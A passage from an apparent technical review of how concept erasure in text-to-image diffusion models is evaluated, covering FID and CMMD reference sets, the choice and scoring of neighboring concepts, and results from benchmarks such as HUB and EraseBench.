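When the reference is a set of real photographs, the base model also gets a score, and the erased model can score higher or lower. *Set You Straight* (2025), for example, compares images generated from 30,000 COCO captions with a reference. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.04 on this measure, and the newer version 2.1 scores slightly worse, at 14.87.

Many erasure papers, including *FlowErase-OPD*, treat a lower FID as a sign of both better and more varied pictures. Lee and Pak tested this assumption in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (May 2026). They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, varying only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better pictures according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. They then computed FID against six sets of real images,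 using prompts matched to each set.

As the pictures improved, FID improved on two datasets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. Results on MJHQ-30K fell between these two patterns. Replacing the Fréchet distance with KID, or Inception features with DINOv2 features, didn't remove this dependence on the dataset.

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly each dataset's images cluster. They averaged the negative logarithm of each real image's distance to its 80th nearest neighbor in feature space, so tighter datasets have higher values. This measure accounted for about 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. A second measure, an estimate of how many directions the features spread across, accounted for about 66%.

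They also compared FID with precision (realism) and recall (coverage of the real images). On FFHQ, precision explained 99% of the variation in FID and recall 67%. On COCO, recall explained 83% and precision 68%. When the reference images are as varied as COCO, FID tends to reward coverage more than realism, so more realistic images can get a worse score if they are also more alike.

The explanation rests on only six datasets, and most of its support comes from the two face datasets. By the clustering measure, COCO (−2.67) is slightly tighter than MJHQ-30K (−2.74), yet FID behaved worse on COCO. The evidence that FID's behavior depends on the dataset is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

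An erasure edit that weakens a prompt's influence may produce looser, more varied pictures, and measuring them against COCO could also give the damaged model a better FID. Lee and Pak recommend tightly clustered references such as FFHQ where possible. Such a reference could suit a study of whether erasing one celebrity harms other faces, but no face dataset can show whether a model still draws tigers or teapots. For such open-ended tests, they recommend reporting the dataset's two clustering measures alongside FID, which makes the score easier to interpret but no more sensitive to a lost concept.

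### The base model's own images as the reference

Comparing an erased model's images with the base model's output avoids the need for reference photographs. Chen and colleagues evaluate TRCE this way, using 3,000 images generated from COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4's images as the reference. They leave the base model's FID blank because it would be a comparison with itself. The table in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) leaves the same cell blank, which suggests the same kind of reference.

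FID scores computed against the two kinds of reference are not directly comparable. In the TRCE results, RECE has an FID of 14.21, which measures its distance from the unedited model. In *Set You Straight*, the unedited model has an FID of 14.04, which measures its distance from that paper's reference set. The similarity of the two scores therefore doesn't show that RECE left the model almost untouched.

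A blank cell also hides how much of each score is sampling error. If the CIFAR photographs in *What FID Hides* are any guide, two independent sets of 3,000 images from the same model would score about 16. In the TRCE comparison on sexual content, the six weight-editing competitors, along with SLD and SAFREE, which intervene during generation, scored between 10.50 and 17.44. The score from sampling error alone could be much lower than 16, especially if the TRCE comparison used the same seeds for both models. Running the base model twice with different seeds and reporting the FID between the two sets would measure it with little compute.

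Measuring FID against the base model's images favors methods that change the model as little as possible. SPM had the best FID in that comparison, at 10.50, though an unmodified model would have scored better. SPM's images still contained nudity for 67.4% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 79.0% for the base model. FID against this reference does reveal severe damage. When MACE erased all seven kinds of unsafe content together, its FID rose to 56.33, compared with 12.11 for TRCE.

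Fuchi and Takagi objected to this kind of reference in 2024, arguing that earlier studies had no justification for treating the original model's images as ground truth because those images are often wrong. Stable Diffusion's Tokyo Tower didn't have the shape of the real one, and its pictures of R2D2 didn't match the prompt. They considered the proper standard to be a model retrained from scratch without the target's images, the usual reference in machine unlearning research. Retraining wasn't feasible for them, and CLIP's training data isn't public. They also rejected FID because they thought it couldn't reflect diversity outside limited datasets, so they relied mainly on looking at images and used CLIP score as their only metric.

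Their objection is strongest for the target, since the base model's pictures can't show what should replace an erased concept, and weaker for preserved capability. Someone who erases a celebrity from a model usually wants the rest of the model to stay as it was, errors included, and a retrained model might also draw neighboring concepts differently. But the base model's errors make it a poor standard for quality, because an edit that accidentally corrected its pictures of Tokyo Tower would lose points.

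Such a reference also favors methods whose training already pulls them towards the base model. TRCE includes a loss that keeps the edited model's noise predictions for an empty prompt close to the original's:

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \|\hat\epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t, \varnothing, t)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a partly denoised image at step $t$, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the edited model's prediction. Adding this loss lowered FID against the base model from 14.64 to 12.08. CLIP score, which uses no reference images, rose only from 30.44 to 30.71. The loss probably protects quality to some extent, but FID against the base model partly measures how well the training achieved its own objective. It also penalizes changes to pictures that don't make them worse.

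Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring has the same advantage. Its training keeps the outputs for the anchor concept and the noise prediction for an empty prompt close to the base model's. Chatthee and colleagues measure preservation by CMMD between images from the base and erased models, using the 5,000 COCO captions described earlier. For celebrities and styles, they also use 50 other celebrities or 50 other styles, with 25 images each.

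When the erased models' images are compared with the base model's, the methods differ clearly even on COCO captions. After nudity erasure, the CMMD was 1.43 for their method, 4.05 for UCE, 13.94 for ESD and 139.47 for STEREO, a method built to resist attacks. Judging by their size, these figures are the usual CMMD multiplied by another 1,000. On that scale, the base model's CMMD against photographs in EraseEval would be 521, so differences as small as UCE's would be easy to miss.

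Photographs would be unreliable reference images here. CMMD is a squared distance, so the triangle inequality applies to its square root. If a model has a CMMD of 0.00405 from the base model, and the base model has a CMMD of 0.521 from the photographs, the model's CMMD from the photographs could be anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.62. The same amount of change could therefore look like a clear improvement or a clear loss, depending on its direction. The range is only an illustration, because the 0.00405 and 0.521 figures come from different sets of captions.

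Using the base model's images as the reference still can't reveal damage to concepts that the prompts don't cover. Chatthee and colleagues conclude that existing methods can preserve the broad concepts in COCO, but that preserving close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved. For nudity and copyrighted characters, they report only the COCO test because no standard set of comparable concepts exists. The score of 1.43 after nudity erasure is good evidence that the model can still draw everyday scenes, but it doesn't show whether the model can still draw swimwear or classical statues.

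## Choosing and scoring neighboring concepts

COCO captions rarely mention the concepts that an erasure puts most at risk, so researchers have to prompt for those concepts directly, for example by requesting tigers after erasing "cat". The result can depend on which concepts they test and how they judge whether an image shows the right one. When Kumari and colleagues erased Snoopy, they tested beagles, basset hounds, harriers and English foxhounds. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also erases Snoopy, but tests Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. Only the second set would reveal that a method had ruined other cartoon characters while leaving real dogs intact.

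### Rules for picking neighbors

Evaluators can choose neighboring concepts from a class hierarchy. Saha and colleagues use one for objects, and WordNet, a dictionary database that files each noun under a broader one, covers far more concepts. A hierarchy gives everyone the same list and settles in advance that everything filed below the target belongs to it. But it reflects how people classify things, and a generator may confuse concepts that are far apart in the hierarchy, such as a leopard and a leopard-print coat, which look alike in many ways.

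Choosing neighbors by how close their text embeddings are to the target's has the best theoretical support when the erasure method edits cross-attention, because the damage from those edits grows with the overlap between text vectors. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2026) starts from a large pool of concepts, such as Wikipedia titles, and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target's. It filters out abstract terms with a model that rates concreteness and obscure ones by Wikipedia page views, then ranks the rest by visual similarity according to CLIP. This list determines which concepts the paper's erasure method protects. The evaluation instead uses the other classes in two photo datasets, one of flowers and one of dog breeds.

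Without such filters, text embeddings can give odd neighbors. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee et al., 2024) used CLIP to find words close to each target. For Van Gogh, it found Manet and Renoir, but also Darwin and Woolf, who have little in common with him except a famous surname. Such words are worth testing because an edit may well damage them, but few people would consider them neighbors. Text embeddings are also of little help with methods like ESD-u, which change layers that don't read the prompt.

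Choosing neighbors by visual likeness means comparing image features instead. This finds look-alikes with unrelated names but misses concepts that have only a word in common. For example, Lu and colleagues found that Bill Murray was hard to preserve when they erased a group of celebrities that included Bill Clinton, because the two share a first name.

Erasing one concept in a common pair, such as "salt and pepper", could also damage the other, because the model may have learned to associate them from captions that mention both. This rule is narrow because most concepts have no regular partner.

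Asking a language model is quick and works for any target. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT list the concepts most similar to each object or character, then kept the best four that the base model could draw. Wei and colleagues also used ChatGPT for EMMA. But the list can change with the wording of the request or the version of the model, and no rule explains why a concept is missing. Choosing by hand can make a benchmark harder to expand. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduces the EraseBench benchmark, suggests automating the choice so that the benchmark can grow.

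For styles, the obvious neighbors are artists of the same movement, such as Monet and Renoir, but studies have often chosen neighbors more loosely. Kumari and colleagues gave each of their four target artists the other three as neighbors, plus the painter Jeremy Mann, so Van Gogh's neighbors included Salvador Dalí and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Lu and colleagues drew 200 artists from a database of artists Stable Diffusion can imitate and split them into 100 to erase and 100 to keep. Grouping by movement would be stricter, but it doesn't help with living illustrators who belong to no recognized movement, and they are often the ones who want their style erased.

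### What each rule gives for "cat"

The first two lists below come from fixed collections. The others are plausible examples, and the exact words would depend on the model used.

| Rule | Neighbors of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Other classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset | airplane, automobile, bird, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |
| Hierarchy (WordNet's other felines) | lion, tiger, leopard, cheetah, jaguar |
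| Text embeddings | kitten, kitty, feline, dog, puppy |
| Visual likeness | lynx, fox, red panda, Pomeranian |
| Words in pairs | dog, mouse |
| Language model | lion, tiger, lynx, dog, rabbit |
| Shared group (the counterpart of an art movement) | dog, rabbit, hamster, goldfish |

"Dog" is on five of the seven lists and "tiger" on only two. The CIFAR-10 list includes no wild felines, so a study that used it could report perfect preservation for a model that can no longer draw them.

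The lists also differ in what they treat as a cat. WordNet classifies lynx as a kind of wildcat, and wildcat as a kind of cat, so a lynx should be erased along with the target, but by visual similarity it is a neighbor that should be preserved. Most entries in the text-embedding list are other words for cats or kittens, which a thorough erasure should remove. Lu and colleagues count "feline", "kitty" and "housecat" as synonyms of "cat", so their test rewards a method for erasing "feline", although tigers are felines too.

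Damage can spread to neighboring concepts through similar wording, similar appearance or shared training captions, so a study would do best to combine several rules for choosing neighbors and settle the list before generating any images.

### Scoring with classifiers and CLIP

Most tests score a neighboring concept by the share of its images that a judge accepts. Let $p_t(k)$ be that share for prompts of concept $k$ after target $t$ is erased from the model, and let $p_0(k)$ be the base model's share.

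Concept Ablation's test from 2023 uses CLIP as the judge. Kumari and colleagues call the neighbors "surrounding concepts". They took ten prompts written for the target, such as "What a cute Grumpy cat", replaced the target's name with the neighbor's, and generated 200 images per neighbor. Their accuracy score for a neighbor $k$ is

$$p_t(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos(u_i, v_k) > \cos(u_i, v_a)\right]$$

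Here $u_i$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$, $v_k$ is its vector for the neighbor's name and $v_a$ is its vector for the anchor concept. The bracket equals 1 when the image is closer to "British Shorthair cat" than to "cat". This shows whether the neighbor has turned into the anchor, the most likely failure for a method that maps everything to the anchor. Because the test compares only two names, it cannot detect that a British Shorthair has turned into a Persian. Kumari and colleagues also report the CLIP score for each neighbor and the KID between the two models' images.

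For the ten ESD-u models that each had one object class erased, also from 2023, Gandikota and colleagues used a trained ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50. They generated 500 images of each class and, for each erased class, averaged the accuracy on the other nine:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq t} p_t(k)$$

This average needs its own baseline for every target, because leaving out a class that the base model draws badly raises the baseline. Erasing "cassette player" and erasing "golf ball" left the other nine classes with similar averages, 64.5% and 65.6%. The base model's averages on those same sets of classes were 85.1% and 76.1%, so the losses were 20.6 and 10.5 points.

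A trained classifier's labels also complicate scoring. ImageNet has separate labels for "cassette", "cassette player" and "tape player", which may partly explain the base model's very low score on cassette players. It has five labels for domestic cats but none for "cat" in general, so researchers have to combine the five. It also has two "crane" labels, one for the bird and one for the machine, so researchers have to decide which one the prompt "a crane" refers to before they can score it fairly.

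Lu and colleagues moved the test to CIFAR-10 in 2024. They erased each of its ten classes in turn, generated 200 images for each of the other nine, and classified them with CLIP, presumably by choosing among the ten class names. They call the average accuracy on those nine classes specificity. Telling a truck from a frog is so easy that the base model scored 98.63%, and six of the seven erasure methods were within two points of it, while ESD-u scored 86.76%. UCE lost only 0.2 points, compared with 8.5 points on similar objects in EMMA. With "cat" erased, MACE scored 98.85% on the other nine, above the base model's 98.60%, but that gap is within the sampling error for 1,800 images. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses 200 images for each of nine remaining classes and CLIP as the judge, and describes those classes as "unrelated". They are distant concepts for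 most targets, so the test shows widespread damage much better than it shows damage to neighbors.

The plain CLIP score can miss fine distinctions. After Shi and colleagues used SPM to erase the Chesapeake Bay retriever, accuracy on the other dog breeds was 60%, compared with a baseline of 100%. The CLIP score, apparently computed on the same breeds, was 34.96, compared with a baseline of 34.97. Most of the pictures probably still showed dogs that roughly matched their prompts, and showing the wrong breed barely changes the score.

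### Detecting faces and styles

For celebrities, Lu and colleagues used a face detector released by GIPHY. They chose 200 people whose generated portraits it recognized more than 99% of the time, erased up to 100 of them and tested the other 100. A detector like this is reliable, but it can't score neighbors who aren't in its training data. It also needs a face in the image, so Lu and colleagues reported how many images contained one. They found that ESD often produced images without a face.

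Styles are harder, because there is no equally reliable detector. Lu and colleagues fell back on the CLIP score between an image and a prompt such as "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) takes another route and first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a purpose-built dataset of stylized images, so that the base model has learned every style in the test. Erasure comes afterwards, and a classifier scores what survives. For an erased style $t$, with $S$ the set of styles and $O$ the set of objects, the two retention scores are

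$$\mathrm{IRA}_t = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{s \in S,\, s \neq t} p_t(s), \qquad \mathrm{CRA}_t = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} p_t(o)$$

When the target is a style, in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) covers all the other styles and cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) covers objects. When the target is an object, IRA covers the other objects and CRA covers styles. The split is useful because an edit that leaves styles intact may still break objects. But IRA weights all the other styles equally, however closely they resemble the target. If a test has 50 other styles, losing the closest one completely lowers IRA by only two points. The results also come from a model fine-tuned on neatly labeled styles, and damage may spread differently in a model that learned Van Gogh's style from web captions.

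### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, covers seven methods and 33 targets (ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and video-game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content), with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model. They leave out ordinary objects because they consider erasing something as general as "car" unrealistic.

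Their test of neighbors is called pinpoint-ness. For each target they take the 100 WordNet words with the highest CLIP scores, generate ten images per word from the prompt "a photo of" followed by the word, and report the share of images that show it. These are the averages for the ten celebrity targets, with the share of images that still showed the target and the FID on 30,000 COCO captions:

| Model | Target still shown | Pinpoint-ness | FID |
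|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.8% | 0.698 | 13.20 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.696 | 13.71 |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 0.676 | 13.92 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 0.563 | 15.75 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 0.469 | 12.98 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 0.384 | 14.00 |
| Receler | 0.8% | 0.337 | 13.92 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 0.127 | 23.65 |

The paper's summary table lists these pinpoint-ness figures under art styles, but the detailed results, which name each celebrity, show that they belong under celebrities. Selective Amnesia performed worst, keeping less than a fifth of the base model's score, even though it uses a continual learning technique that penalizes changes to the weights most important for older abilities.

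FID reflected the severe damage from Selective Amnesia but little of the damage from other methods. Concept Ablation and Receler had the same FID, but Receler drew only half as many of the close concepts. MACE had the best FID in the table, better than the base model's, even though its pinpoint-ness score fell by a third. UCE nearly matched the base model on close concepts but had a worse FID than MACE.

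UCE's result doesn't hold for every kind of target. Its average for art styles was 0.371, compared with 0.482 for the base model. For celebrities, the gap of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful, even with 10,000 images per model.

Moon and colleagues use the simplest possible prompts here, although elsewhere in the paper they criticize plain prompts as unrealistic. Their celebrity prompts, written by a language model, describe whole scenes, and the face detector found the celebrity in only 62.8% of the base model's images. Close concepts might also do worse in longer prompts.

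Some of the neighboring words are ambiguous. Among Taylor Swift's neighbors, "prince" could mean the musician or a royal, and "madonna" could mean the singer or the Virgin Mary. "Stitch", a neighbor of Pikachu, could be a Disney character or a piece of sewing. The benchmark's detector may reduce this problem. For concepts that have no classifier, Moon and colleagues show a vision-language model three of the base model's pictures for the same prompt and ask whether the new picture contains the same concept. If they scored the WordNet words this way, which seems likely, the base model's pictures determine which meaning counts.

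A question-answering model makes mistakes too, and Moon and colleagues measured them on pictures with known labels. Their main model, InternVL2.5-8B, recognized 83.2% of the Disney characters and wrongly reported a character in 1.5% of the other images. For styles the rates were 82.5% and 4.7%. If a detector finds a concept that is present with probability $h$ and reports an absent one with probability $f$, and the true share of correct images is $q$, the measured share is

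$$p = hq + f(1-q) = f + (h-f)\,q$$

The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by $h - f$, which is 0.817 for the characters. If the same error rates applied to the WordNet words, MACE's measured loss of 0.229 would correspond to a true loss of about 0.28.

The formula assumes that the detector makes the same errors on both models' images. Wei and colleagues found that their object classifier did much worse on images from edited models, which can make the loss look larger than it is. Results also depend on which detector is used. InternVL recognized 92.2% of Expressionist images and Qwen2.5-VL recognized 57.5%, but on Ukiyo-e prints InternVL recognized 72.8% and Qwen2.5-VL 95.5%. Labeling a few hundred images by hand, from both the base and the erased model, would show how reliable the detector is.

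### Measuring the change from the base model

A neighbor's score can be compared with the base model's score on the same neighbor by the difference, $p_0 - p_t$, or by the share that survived, $p_t / p_0$, and the two can give different impressions. When ESD erased Pikachu, pinpoint-ness fell from 0.765 to 0.572, and when it erased Luigi, from 0.350 to 0.173. The losses of 0.193 and 0.177 are nearly equal, but the model kept 75% of its original score in the first case and 49% in the second. A low baseline also limits how large the difference can be, since a concept that the base model draws correctly 15% of the time can't lose more than 15 percentage points.

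Kumari et al. and Lu et al. avoid the problem by testing only concepts that the base model draws well. This makes losses easier to see but leaves out rarer concepts, which erasure could damage more easily.

Keeping only the cases the base model gets right can also create losses that aren't real. Shi and colleagues list the base model at exactly 100% on both flowers and dog breeds, which suggests that they either filtered this way or rescaled the scores. If a classifier accepts 70% of the base model's pictures of each breed and a study keeps only those prompts and seeds, the base model scores 100% by construction. An edit that changed every picture without making the model worse would then score about 70%, because each new picture would still have about a 30% chance of being rejected. Retesting the base model with new seeds would show how much of a loss comes from the filter.

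Every accuracy that Shi and colleagues report for an erased class is a multiple of 4%, which fits a sample of only 25 images.

The error margin for a difference between two models, each with $n$ images, comes from the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n}}$$

and a rough 95% margin is twice that. With ten images per word, as in the pinpoint-ness test, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has a standard error of 0.2, so it could easily be chance. The same fall over 500 images has a standard error of 0.028 and is clearly real. Using the same seeds for both models usually narrows the margin. If the base model alone succeeds on $b$ seeds and the erased model alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

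$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 200 seeds, only the base model generates the neighboring concept correctly on $b = 30$, and only the erased model does on $c = 10$. The loss is then 10 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points. If the base model scored 80%, treating the two sets of images as independent would give a standard error of about 4.3 points.

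More images don't make up for too few neighbors. Kumari and colleagues report standard errors below 0.005 for their CLIP scores, but they tested only four neighbors per target, so these standard errors apply to the tested concepts and not to neighbors in general.

Some studies don't use a judge and instead measure how far each neighbor's images have moved from the base model's, as *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* does with CMMD. This avoids label confusion, but distances for different concepts aren't comparable. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, after an existing method, AdaVD, erased Snoopy, the FID was 6.07 for legislators and 5.72 for Mickey Mouse. Legislators are unrelated to Snoopy, so their higher score may only mean that pictures of legislators vary more.

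### When a neighbor is partly the target

A defender of an erasure method can object that a neighbor sometimes overlaps with the target, so some loss is intended. Nemo is a clownfish, and Kumari and colleagues include clownfish among the concepts that should survive Nemo's erasure. Moon and colleagues cite Minnie Mouse as a concept that removing Mickey Mouse might wrongly destroy. Four of the seven methods they tested, including UCE and MACE, did not draw her in any of ten images after erasing Mickey. A company removing Mickey for copyright reasons would probably welcome that loss.

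The overlap is even harder to avoid with styles. In the ESD user study, people saw five works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely another image was to be by the same artist. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, and real works by a similar artist averaged 3.16. An edit that removed everything the raters associated with the first artist would probably also remove some of the similar artist's style.

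Formal definitions of erasure tend to assume that this problem has already been solved. *SELECT* (2025) describes many methods as choosing a weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t), f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r), f_W(C_r)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's behavior, $W$ its original weights, $c_t$ the target, $a$ the anchor, $C_r$ the set of other concepts, $D$ a measure of difference and $\lambda$ a weight. Every concept is either the target or in $C_r$, and whatever is in $C_r$ should stay exactly as it was. The formula has no place for a clownfish that should lose its resemblance to Nemo and remain a clownfish. Fuchi and Takagi come closer with a separate criterion for related concepts, which checks whether they still bring the target back.

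The objection is reasonable for Minnie Mouse but much weaker for the other concepts that disappeared, since someone who asks for Pikachu's removal doesn't want to lose bananas too. After ESD erased Mickey Mouse, the model's success at drawing a king fell from seven images in ten to none. After ESD erased Pikachu, its success at drawing bananas fell from eight in ten to two. After MACE erased Pikachu, the model drew bananas in the wrong color, apparently because it had lost yellow along with the character.

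Researchers can limit disputes over which neighbors belong to the target by stating their choices before the test and reporting doubtful cases separately from clear ones. It also helps to look at what the model generates in place of a neighbor. If erasing Nemo makes a prompt for a clownfish produce a well-formed fish of another species, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is damage. A smear of orange noise would show that the edit has broken something, even if clownfish count as part of the target.

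## What happens to neighboring concepts after erasure

Two benchmarks from 2025, EraseBench and SEE, measured how well several erased models still generate concepts that should survive erasure. Both found heavy losses for concepts close to the erased one. SEE also found large losses across everyday objects in general, which conflicts with EMMA's results for the same objects and the same base model.

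### Four kinds of neighbor

Amara and colleagues created EraseBench for *Erasing More Than Intended?*, which they presented at ICCV in 2025. The benchmark contains more than 100 concepts. The candidates came from language models, the ImageNet hierarchy and, for artists, the WikiArt collection, and the team dropped any concept that existing generators consistently drew badly. The neighbors of each target fall into four groups:

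| Relation to the target | Example target | Neighbors that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | koala | sloth, tree kangaroo, wombat, Tasmanian devil |
| Similar artists | Degas | Mary Cassatt, Berthe Morisot |
| Subset-superset | ukulele | acoustic guitar, violin |
| Paired words | lock | key |

The name of the third group is misleading because the neighbors in it are mostly siblings in a hierarchy, much like the visually similar ones. A violin, for example, is neither a kind of ukulele nor a category that includes ukuleles.

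Amara and colleagues ran five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Where a method needed a substitute for the target, they used an empty prompt. Each concept had more than ten prompts, ranging from "A tiger" to a sentence about a tiger on a rocky outcrop, and the models drew ten images per prompt. CLIP then classified the images. These are the average accuracies in percent, together with how often CLIP still recognized the target after an object's erasure:

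| Model | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

Four of the five methods lost about 20 points on similar objects, while UCE lost only 2.3. UCE did better partly because it erased less. CLIP still detected the target in 41.8% of UCE's images, compared with 8% to 25% for the other methods.

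UCE's small average loss also seems to depend on which neighbors are counted. The detailed results cover three neighbors for each of three object targets (cat, goat and seal) out of ten. UCE lost 14 points on average on these nine neighbors, so it must have lost much less on the others, or even improved on them. ESD lost 22 points on the nine, close to its overall average of 19. Erasing "goat" with UCE cut the score for sheep from 99% to 37%, far below the scores with ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn.

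Accuracy fell most on similar artists, where the model kept only a third of its original accuracy after erasure with Receler. Accuracy on the subset-superset neighbors also fell, from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler.

The results for paired words support the idea that erasing a concept can damage others that appear in the same captions, since a key doesn't look much like a lock. Erasing "lock" lowered accuracy on "key" from 98% to 83% with UCE, 59% with ESD and 30% with Receler. The effect varies between pairs, and erasing "cup" lowered accuracy on "saucer" by 7 to 19 points.

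In the detailed results for cat, goat and seal, two distant concepts, "hot air balloon" and "house", stayed at 100% for every method. Amara and colleagues conclude that erasure has little or no effect on unrelated concepts. Two very easy concepts are weak evidence for this conclusion, especially since Gandikota and colleagues had already found that ESD-u damages unrelated object classes.

CLIP accuracy is also an imperfect measure for closely related concepts. The base model scored 53% on "seal" but 95% on "fur seal", probably because CLIP labeled many pictures of seals with a more specific name. After UCE erased "seal", the score for "seal" rose to 74%. Amara and colleagues describe the ibex as completely gone from the images after Receler erased "goat", but CLIP accuracy for "ibex" was 45%, compared with 46% for the base model.

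### Missing animals and distorted ones

Amara and colleagues used several measures besides CLIP, including Gecko, in which a multimodal model (here Gemini 1.5) writes questions about a prompt and then answers them from the image. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. They applied it to 6,246 prompt-image pairs for four erasure targets (cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh). On concepts that should be preserved, the base model scored 77.6, compared with 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE. All three drops were statistically significant.

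These drops are smaller than the losses in CLIP accuracy partly because long prompts produce many questions about scenery. After MACE erased "cat", the prompt about the tiger on a rocky outcrop gave a picture that still matched part of the description but had no tiger. Such a picture loses points only on the questions about the animal. When Amara and colleagues counted only questions about whether an object was present, on prompts for visually similar objects, the score fell from 89.0% to 83.1% for AdvUnlearn, 80.3% for UCE and 67.1% for MACE. UCE no longer had the smallest drop, and its loss of 8.7 points was well above its 2.3-point loss in CLIP accuracy.

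A picture can also show the right animal and still be bad. To measure this, Amara and colleagues used a model called RAHF, which learned from people's ratings of generated images. Its artifact score is higher when a picture has fewer visible flaws:

| Erased target | Base model | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 87.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Goat | 83.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
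| Lock | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 66.2 |
| Goldfish | 84.2 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

UCE lost between 6 and 15 points here and scored worst of the three after "cat" was erased. The visible faults included misaligned body parts, cropped or shrunken animals, and blur. A classifier that only detects whether a tiger is present would count many of these images as correct. The lock results are the least certain, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points for the erased models, and the separate aesthetic score didn't fall for that target. The table covers only related concepts, so it can't show whether the distortion is confined to the target's neighbors or affects everything the model generates.

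In a small human study, eleven people from the research team's institution each saw 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived erasure. One image in each pair came from the base model and the other from a model edited with UCE, in random order. Participants chose the image with better overall quality, the one with fewer distortions and the one that better matched the label, or answered "neutral". They preferred the base model's images on quality and distortions, and leaned towards them on matching the label, though that result was closer to neutral. This fits the automatic scores, which suggest that the edited model usually draws the right concept but with lower image quality.

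Nine other people compared the base model with AdvUnlearn and also preferred the base model on all three questions. Both groups were small and came from a narrow pool. Choosing between two images also shows only which one people prefer, not how bad the other one is.

### Protecting neighbors by naming them

One way to protect neighboring concepts is to add them to the retain set. Amara and colleagues tested this by erasing "cat" and adding concepts to the retain set one at a time. Adding unrelated concepts such as house, elephant and boat didn't prevent the distortions. Adding similar animals such as tiger and panther helped, but the pictures were still worse than the base model's, and cats gradually reappeared as they added more similar animals. The evidence for this trade-off is a set of sample pictures, which show the direction of the effect but not its size.

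The algebra of closed-form edits gives a reason to expect it. Take the simple edit from the first section, which tries to shift the output for the target vector $c$ by $s$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the total change. Now require that the outputs for all protected concepts stay exactly where they were. The edit can then use only $c_\perp$, the part of $c$ that no combination of the protected vectors can reproduce. The target's output moves by

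$$s\,\frac{\|c_\perp\|^2}{\lambda + \|c_\perp\|^2}$$

Suppose $c$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With nothing protected, the target moves 91% of the intended distance. If the edit protects "tiger", whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to "cat", $\|c_\perp\|^2$ drops to 0.36 and the target moves 78% of the distance. If protecting more neighbors reduces it to 0.1, the target moves half the distance, and the model may well generate cats again.

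Protecting one neighbor can harm another. An unprotected concept with vector $e$ moves by $s\,(c_\perp \cdot e)/(\lambda + \|c_\perp\|^2)$. Suppose "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat" but only 0.5 to "tiger". Protecting "tiger" then increases the movement of "dog" from 73% to 87% of the intended shift. These similarities are invented, and UCE penalizes changes to protected concepts without strictly forbidding them, so real effects would be milder.

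Choosing a better anchor didn't solve the problem either. Amara and colleagues mapped Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat to "Internet meme", and the models still struggled to draw related concepts well. Erasing a target together with its synonyms worked better. The average artifact score for visually similar objects was then 78.3, compared with 71.9 for erasing the target alone and 71.4 for erasing it together with unrelated concepts. This gain is surprising, since a larger edit might be expected to do more harm, and they don't establish why it happens.

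### How damage changes with distance

EraseBench sorts neighbors by kind, while SEE, a benchmark by Saha and colleagues, arranges objects in a hierarchy and measures how far each concept is from the target. SEE combines the 79 COCO objects other than "person" with sizes (small, medium or large), colors (red, green or blue) and materials (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each object has 64 prompts, made up of the bare name, 9 prompts with one attribute, 27 with two and 27 with three. The full set has 5,056 prompts, including unlikely ones such as "an image of a small red wooden giraffe".

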